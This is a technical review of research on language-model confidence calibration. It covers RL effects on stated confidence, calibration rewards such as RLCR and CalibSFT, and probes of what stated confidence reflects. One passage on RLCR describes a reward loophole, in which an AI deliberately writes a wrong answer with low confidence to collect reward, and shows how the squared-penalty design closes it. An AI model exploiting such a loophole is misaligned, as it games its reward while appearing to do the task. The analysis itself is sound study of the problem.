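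In Ma and colleagues' plot for the 2024 AIME problems, average confidence rises from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. They report 42.5% accuracy for the trained model, so an average confidence of 0.98 would require an ECE of at least 0.55, but they report 0.370 for token confidence. Because these figures conflict, the fall in AUROC is better evidence that confidence became less useful than the measured overconfidence is.

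The fall in AUROC after training may depend on how the model reasons. On MATH-500, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.566 to 0.475 in Ma and colleagues' experiment but rose from 0.652 to 0.676 in Wang and colleagues'. Both started from Qwen3-8B and used the same collection of training problems. The most obvious difference is that Ma and colleagues' model had its thinking mode off, while Wang and colleagues' model wrote a reasoning trace first. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the trace supplies much of the information. But the prompts and training settings also differed, and a model that solves nearly 90% of the problems leaves few errors to rank.

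These experiments requested stated confidence inline, so the request may have changed the answers. In Ma and colleagues' results, accuracy is 2.6 points lower in the stated-confidence rows than in the token-confidence rows before training, and 3.0 points lower after it. If the token-confidence prompts left out the request, asking for a number lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount at both checkpoints, so it hardly affected the measured gain in accuracy.

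### Why supervised training repaired token confidence

Xie and colleagues used two kinds of token confidence. For questions with fixed options, they took the probability of the chosen option as a share of the total for all the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

This is a version of P(True), and the model never writes a number. Their starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained three copies of it on the same data, which included the yes-or-no question, using a different method for each:

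| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.782 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 0.820 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.806 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.813 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues claim in their summary that reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Only the lower AUROC of the DPO version supports this. Reinforcement learning left AUROC almost unchanged, and both methods lowered ECE. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy. This is plausible for reinforcement learning, which raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ECE by 2.8. But DPO lowered ECE by 4.6 points and raised accuracy by only 3.1, so something else must have contributed to the drop in ECE.

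Supervised training improved stated confidence by much more than the change in accuracy can explain. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908.

A simple case shows why the training method matters for a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose the model can't tell a group of answers apart, and 70% of them are correct. Let $y$ be the probability it gives to "Yes". If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward is

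$$0.7y + 0.3(1-y) = 0.3 + 0.4y,$$

which is highest at $y = 1$. Supervised training instead minimizes

$$-0.7\log y - 0.3\log(1-y),$$

which is lowest at $y = 0.7$. Rewarding correct verdicts pushes the probability to 0 or 1, while supervised training moves it to the true frequency.

Before supervised training, the model's confidence was usually either very low or very high. In one test on TriviaQA, a system looked up documents whenever the model's confidence on a question was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%, so fewer than 6% of the answers had a confidence between those values. After training, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system looked things up.

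All seven test tasks were also training tasks, so these results don't show whether the repair carries over to unfamiliar questions. They also don't show that stated confidence would improve. The training preserved accuracy because, on open questions, Xie and colleagues used correct solutions that the model itself had written. Training on the original GSM8K solutions cut accuracy on that set from 92.5% to 83.1%.

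The 2025 and 2026 papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with ordinary ones and found that the longer traces made stated confidence more accurate. The 2026 experiments gave further reinforcement learning to models that had already been through it, which raised stated confidence slightly and had mixed effects on ranking. Much of the evidence for extreme confidence after reinforcement learning comes from token probabilities.

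### Adding a reward for calibration

If the ordinary reward ignores the stated number, an obvious remedy is to include it. Damani, Puri and colleagues did this with RLCR, which they introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* in 2025. With $Y$ for the correctness label and $C$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = Y - (C - Y)^2.$$

A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns −0.01.

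The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when the model states the true probability.

The square is essential because an absolute penalty, $|C - Y|$, rewards exaggeration. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected absolute penalty is 0.42 if the model states 70% but only 0.30 if it states 100%. Ma and colleagues' own method uses an absolute penalty, but its target mixes the response's label with the share of correct answers among several responses to the same question. Suppose the two count equally and the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a question it solves 70% of the time. The targets are then 0.85 for correct answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, and the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating 0.85,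 not 0.70. The method still produced well-calibrated confidence in their tests, so the flaw may matter little when the model can tell many of its right and wrong answers apart.

RLCR also has to discourage the trick of writing a bad answer and stating low confidence in it. When the model states $c = p$, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average and a certainly wrong one earns 0, so the model still does best by looking for the answer most likely to be correct. With the penalty alone, the first would earn −0.21 and the second 0, and a deliberate mistake would pay.

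The logarithmic score fails this test, although it also rewards honest probabilities. If it replaced the squared penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. This is less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence. Wang and colleagues describe a method called ReDoubt that avoids this problem by applying a bounded logarithmic score only after a first round of training for accuracy.

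Results differ on whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues' RLCR model averaged 56.5% on mathematics. They compare this with 60.4% for plain RLVR, but that figure comes from the rows for token confidence. In the rows for stated confidence, plain RLVR averaged 57.4%, so the drop was only about one point. It was larger on some sets, including the 2024 AIME, where RLCR scored 32.8% and RLVR 40.0%, though that set has only 30 problems. Wang and colleagues found no average drop, with RLCR at 65.3% on mathematics and RLVR at 64.2%.

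### When a model rarely tries a low number

A calibration reward can only reinforce numbers that the model sometimes writes. The models in Wang and colleagues' study rarely stated less than 50% confidence before training. Wang and colleagues show mathematically why such a habit is hard to break. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the model's internal score for that value is

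$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training pushes a model only weakly towards a better confidence number if the model rarely writes that number. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model writes 95% in 98 of 100 cases and 50% in the other two. The push towards 50% is 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong. Training also typically samples only a few responses to each question. These experiments sampled eight, and if the model wrote 50% in only two of 100 cases, 85% of such groups wouldn't include it.

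Training with three methods that use calibration rewards, including RLCR, lowered the models' average confidence towards their accuracy. As expected, it did not make their confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142 and the Brier score improved, but AUROC fell from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

Wang and colleagues' final tests are more favorable to RLCR: on both kinds of questions, AUROC was higher than before training. These training runs discarded any question on which all eight responses were correct or all were wrong, which may explain the difference. If the training curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the easiest and hardest ones, and a model can't raise its AUROC just by recognizing them. As the model improved, more questions would have become too easy to keep, making ranking even harder.

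Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The original model writes 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's label, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct responses get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. Most raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, so they sampled the same number of responses for each of 100 target values. The model learns to state confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

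This table gives the results for stated confidence on the same question sets as before:

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.440 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.585 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.464 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.672 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.457 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

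CalibSFT isn't enough by itself. A response that is certainly wrong gets a target of 0.40 if the model solves the question 80% of the time, so the targets don't teach the true probability for each response. CALIBER separates the two kinds of target by asking for two numbers. CalibSFT also samples all target values equally, so it trains the model on far more low confidences than easy questions justify. After CalibSFT alone, ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.034 to 0.306, although the model still solved about 95% of the problems. RLCR then lowered ECE to 0.028. On non-mathematical questions, CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC, which suggests that supervised confidence training may not transfer well.

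CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning alone for all five methods that Wang and colleagues tried, in average ECE and average AUROC and on both kinds of questions. The gains were largest where overconfidence had been worst. On MinervaMath, a hard set, RLCR alone reduced ECE from 0.477 to 0.231 but raised AUROC only from 0.608 to 0.616. Starting from CalibSFT, the same training reached an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.730. On TriviaQA, adding CalibSFT lowered the ECE after RLCR from 0.233 to 0.107 but left AUROC at about 0.82, so the stated confidences matched accuracy more closely but ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as before. ORCE addresses ranking more directly by rewarding the order of the confidences.

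## Does the number track the chance of being right?

Training can bring a stated confidence closer to a model's accuracy without showing what the number reflects. Podolak and Verma write that there is "no scientific consensus on what it represents". Four possibilities lead to different predictions:

- The number may be an estimate of correctness. It should then drop when someone replaces a right answer with a wrong one.
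- It may reflect how plausible the text looks. It should then drop for an absurd answer, but not for a believable wrong one.
- It may reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer. It should then predict what the model does with the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right.
- It may be a habit of phrasing, such as writing 95 after any answer. It should then hardly change at all.

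ECE and AUROC can't show whether a model's reported confidence tracks the chance that its answer is right or only something correlated with it. Plausible answers are right more often than absurd ones, so confidence that only tracks plausibility can still get a respectable AUROC. Researchers therefore change the answer, the reasoning or the model's activations and check whether the reported confidence changes.

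### When the model forms its confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* investigates when a model computes the confidence it reports. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was given a TriviaQA question, the answer it had produced in an earlier run, a line break and a request to choose a confidence label. The model might compute its confidence only at the end of the request, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might do so as soon as it has read the answer and retrieve the result later.

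The line break can separate these two accounts. At the line break, the model has read the answer but not yet the request. If changing the activations there changes the stated confidence, some of the work happens before anyone asks. The experiments changed activations in several ways:

- Steering added a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. At the line break, it raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the request, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect.
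- Patching first replaced the answer with averaged activations, which sent the stated confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back.
- Swapping moved the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect.
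- Blocking stopped one token from reading another. With a short prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, stopping the last token from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of the numbers, no more than a control did. Stopping it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

Confidence information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the number. The paper treats this as the main route, though the blocking results are modest. With the longer labelled prompt, the same block had no effect, which the paper explains by saying that information can also travel through the many tokens of a long request. The line break also mattered in Qwen2.5-7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, replacing the activations at the line break with an average did little, because the reasoning trace also carried confidence information.

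A separate elicitation call therefore needs only the text from the first conversation. The main experiment on Gemma used a later call, in which the model read its saved answer and formed its confidence again. Wording before the answer can influence that confidence, for example by presenting the answer as the model's own, while wording after the answer can only affect what the model does next. Rewording a request that follows a fixed answer therefore tests how the model turns its assessment into a number, or whether it looks at the answer again.

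The paper also tests whether the stored information is just token confidence. Six measures built from token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The comparison is uneven, because the activations contain thousands of numbers and feed directly into the stated confidence. But the 10% shows that the model isn't just reporting its token probabilities. The paper suggests that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, which could still mean an estimate of correctness, a sense of plausibility or a readiness to commit.

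### Confidence and the choice to commit

Kumaran tested the last of these using three separate calls. In the first, a model answered a multiple-choice question. In the second, it rated its confidence in that answer, either on ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or from 0 to 100. In the third, it saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to commit to the answer, which would show it to a user, or abstain. The first two calls didn't mention this choice.

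Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered 2,000 four-option SimpleQA questions and 500 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions without writing any reasoning. For comparison, Kumaran computed a token confidence, which is the probability of the chosen option, and calibrated it on separate questions.

He scored each kind of confidence twice on the same answers, once for predicting correctness and once for predicting abstention. The gap in the table is the AUROC for abstention minus the AUROC for correctness, over the eight combinations of model and question set.

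| Confidence | AUROC for correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token, calibrated | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

Stated confidence on the labelled scale predicted the model's choice better than it predicted correctness in every combination, with a median gap of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token confidence. The standard prompt warned the models that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without the warning, they abstained less, but the pattern was the same. When asked for a number on MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 was plainly giving a default response, as it wrote 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

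Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it reflects only the chance of being right. Suppose a model states its exact chance of being right, its chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and it abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%. Its stated confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.83, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is still wrong three times in ten. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.17, close to the average gap of 0.16 across all 46 of Kumaran's tests of stated confidence.

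Kumaran recognizes this rival explanation and designed a second analysis to test it. For each combination, he fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence $C_i$ from token confidence $T_i$, and kept what the line couldn't explain:

$$r_i = C_i - (\alpha + \beta T_i).$$

A positive residual $r_i$ means that the model stated more confidence than its token confidence would suggest. If stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran argues, removing the part it shares with token confidence should leave noise that predicts neither outcome. He then did the reverse, removing stated confidence from token confidence. These are the median results for the labelled scale:

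| What remains | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the shared part | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence, without the shared part | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of stated confidence predicted abstention in all eight combinations but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, which is separate from any estimate of correctness.

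However, the residuals don't rule out a more ordinary explanation, in which the stated confidence is an estimate of correctness but the same misjudgement affects both the confidence call and the choice call. Suppose a model gives two answers that each have a token confidence of 70% and are equally likely to be right. It rates one at 85% and the other at 55%, and it commits to any answer it rates above 60%. The residuals of +15 and −15 then predict its choices perfectly but don't predict correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. If the misjudgement disappeared before the model chose, the residuals would predict neither.

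His analysis shows that stated confidence and the later choice share something that doesn't track correctness. We could call it readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about correctness. Either way, when one of these models states more confidence than its token probabilities suggest, the excess helps predict what the model will do with the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode, Kimi K2 Think and gpt-oss-120b. The models answered four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, and saw their own traces when rating and choosing. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. Token confidence is a weaker baseline here because nearly all the probability is on one option after a long trace. It was available for seven combinations,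 and stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of them.

Evidence from the models' activations supports the same conclusion but has a similar weakness. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. They predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions they used for the two predictions were almost at right angles, much as Miao and Ungar found separate directions for stated confidence and accuracy in smaller models. But the choice to abstain is easier to predict because the activations and the prompt determine it at temperature 0, while correctness depends on facts that the model may never have learned and that no classifier can find in its activations.

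Steering gives stronger evidence of a causal link. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, removed the part it shared with token confidence, and steered the model along the remaining direction while it chose whether to answer or abstain. Steering towards low confidence made it abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

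### When the answer changes

If the confidence number describes a particular answer, it should change when the answer changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model up to 30 different answers to the same TriviaQA question, or the four options of a multiple-choice question, and recorded the probability the model assigned to every possible confidence value after each answer. They compared these distributions in pairs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69.

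Most divergences were close to zero, and Seo and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. But their limit for counting two distributions as similar, a divergence of 0.1 or less, is generous. For example, a model that always writes either 9 or 0 could write 9 with 90% probability after one answer and 52% after another, and the divergence would still be below 0.1.

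The models' AUROCs are better evidence that something was wrong. Before any training, they were between 0.50 and 0.56, so the stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence that doesn't depend on the answer could still produce an AUROC above 0.5 on questions of mixed difficulty, if it were lower for harder questions. These models' stated confidence therefore barely reflected even the difficulty of the questions.

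Hiding the answer also had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which still stated high confidence when Seo and colleagues replaced it with meaningless padding. But in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, removing the answer lowered Gemma 3 27B's confidence to the lowest label. The two studies removed the answer in different ways, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a result for one model holds for another.

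Seo and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of answers to the same TriviaQA question, one correct and one wrong. The training method, ADVICE, rewards a model for giving the two answers different confidence distributions, for stating more confidence in the correct one, and for making the two confidences add up to 100%. The researchers compared ADVICE with ConfTuner, which trains stated confidence with a version of the Brier score and doesn't specifically teach the model to attend to its answer. The table gives each version's AUROC. LogiQA is a set of logical reasoning questions.

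| Model and training | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 0.562 | 0.508 | 0.505 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ADVICE | 0.770 | 0.692 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConfTuner | 0.663 | 0.582 | 0.544 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.521 |
| Mistral-7B, ADVICE | 0.747 | 0.627 | 0.593 |
| Mistral-7B, ConfTuner | 0.803 | 0.708 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
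| Gemma-2-9B, ADVICE | 0.774 | 0.659 | 0.578 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ConfTuner | 0.827 | 0.757 | 0.714 |

ADVICE improved the ranking everywhere, and afterwards the models stated much lower confidence when the answer was hidden. This shows that at most a few thousand training examples can make stated confidence depend much more on the answer. The gains don't show that ignoring the answer was the main cause of overconfidence, though Seo and colleagues claim it was, because ConfTuner did better on both models that they trained with it themselves. ConfTuner did worse only on Llama, where they used a ready-made version trained on other data.

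Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, replaced wrong answers with true ones in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models answered a question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99 in a second step. Zhao and colleagues measured each model's preference for high numbers just before it wrote the rating, by subtracting its average internal score for values from 0 to 30 from its average for values from 70 to 99.

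They also tried other replacements with the Qwen model on PopQA, a set of factual questions. For example, one of the model's answers was that Henry Feilden was an architect, but he was a politician. The table shows the average change in the model's preference for high numbers over many such questions.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
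| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered the preference by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. If the model has wrongly learned that Feilden was an architect, it should rate "politician" lower, so the first three rows fit a genuine but mistaken estimate of correctness. The last row is harder to explain that way, because "board game" is a far worse answer than "politician" but lowered the preference by almost the same amount.

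This pattern doesn't hold for all wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues searched for the responsible components only in cases where the true answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, leaving out those where it raised confidence. When they ran the same search on the excluded cases, the ten most important components were all different, so the models may respond to a true answer through other components. Kim and Kang's somewhat larger models also behaved differently. They gave plausible wrong answers almost as much confidence as correct ones but rejected unrelated answers.

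Zhao and colleagues also reduced overconfidence by weakening the ten components. For Llama on PopQA, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a moderate strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. The Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.146 at the moderate strength but rose to 0.161 at the higher one. Since the answers hadn't changed, the stronger intervention most likely made the confidences more alike and so less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary relabelling with Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.008 on half of the same questions.

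### When the reasoning changes

A model that judges its own work should lower its confidence when the reasoning contains a mistake. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, do this. They compared the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models before and after VL-Calibration, a training method that rewards accurate confidence.

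Each response described the image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then stated a confidence from 0 to 10. Yang and colleagues replaced one of these parts with a different version and compared the confidence distributions, using the same limit of 0.1 as Seo and colleagues. The table gives the share of pairs within the limit for the smaller model on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
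|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, replacing the reasoning noticeably changed the original model's confidence distribution in about four fifths of pairs. This is evidence against their description of confidence as "largely trajectory-independent", meaning that it depends little on the path to the answer. The effect of training is also less clear than it looks, because the trained model gives separate confidences for its reading of the image and its reasoning. Yang and colleagues average the two divergences, so a change in only one counts half. With 8 billion parameters, the shares for image descriptions were much closer, at 64–73% before training and 70–79% after.

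They also looked for signs of doubt in the models' traces, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". They cut each trace just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence, and asked for a confidence at both points. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original 4-billion-parameter model and 49.0% for the trained model. Neither model's confidence generally fell. But "let me recheck" often introduces a routine check, and the sentence usually ends before the result, so there may be little reason for confidence to fall yet.

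To summarize how much a model relies on its trace, Yang and colleagues propose two scores. TGS-self is the average confidence with the model's own trace visible, minus the average confidence with the trace hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\big[C \mid \text{trace visible}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[C \mid \text{trace hidden}\big].$$

TGS-pair is the average drop in confidence when one part of a correct response contains a planted error, such as a wrong number in the image description or a faulty step in the reasoning. These are the averages over ten sets of questions:

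| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| With VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| With VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have a TGS-self of zero even if it read every trace carefully, so a score near zero is not necessarily a sign that the model ignores its trace, although Yang and colleagues read it that way. For example, the model might state 80% or 20% with the trace visible, averaging 60%, and 60% every time with the trace hidden. Seeing the trace raises its confidence in some answers and lowers it in others, and these changes cancel out in the average. The fall in TGS-self towards zero after training may therefore be part of becoming calibrated.

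TGS-pair doesn't have this problem, and its results are more worrying. A planted error lowered confidence by only five to eight points on average, even though one of the three kinds of error made the final answer wrong. VL-Calibration made the models much better at ranking their answers but slightly less sensitive to planted errors. It may have taught them to recognize hard questions more than to find mistakes, and recognizing hard questions is enough to raise AUROC. InternVL3.5-8B, a model with a different vision system, had a similar TGS-pair of 0.069. All these models are small, and most of the questions were mathematical.

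### Is a useful ranking enough?

Someone deciding which answers to check needs only a number that is usually lower for wrong answers, even if it isn't a readout of an internal probability. A measure of a model's readiness to commit can be useful for this if the model is readier to commit to correct answers, as the models Kumaran tested were. They abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all 24 combinations of model and question set, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Across all his tests, the AUROC of stated confidence for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

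An AUROC reliably above 0.5 shows that the model's stated confidence contains some information about whether its answer is correct. With 500 questions, an AUROC of 0.53 is only about one standard error above chance, so values this low could be due to chance. If the stated confidence reflects only how difficult the question is, it can't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

How useful stated confidence is for ranking answers also depends on what other scores are available. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues added it to a score based on the geometry of a model's reasoning traces. This raised AUROC by 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.006 on GPQA, where the model's repeated ratings varied most. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but added only 0.002 to the geometric score's AUROC, because the geometric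 score already contained nearly all the same information.

The source of the ranking matters more when conditions change. If the number partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, training that makes the model more assertive could raise its stated confidence in both right and wrong answers. A cut-off chosen for the old checkpoint would then let more errors through. AUROC measured on the old checkpoint wouldn't show this, so users need to grade answers from each new checkpoint.

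An evaluator can test whether the number depends on the answer by asking the model, in another fresh call, how confident it is in a plausible alternative. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that assigns 90% confidence both to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim just because someone has presented it. At most one date can be right, so for that question the 90% is no reason to prefer the model's answer to the alternative.
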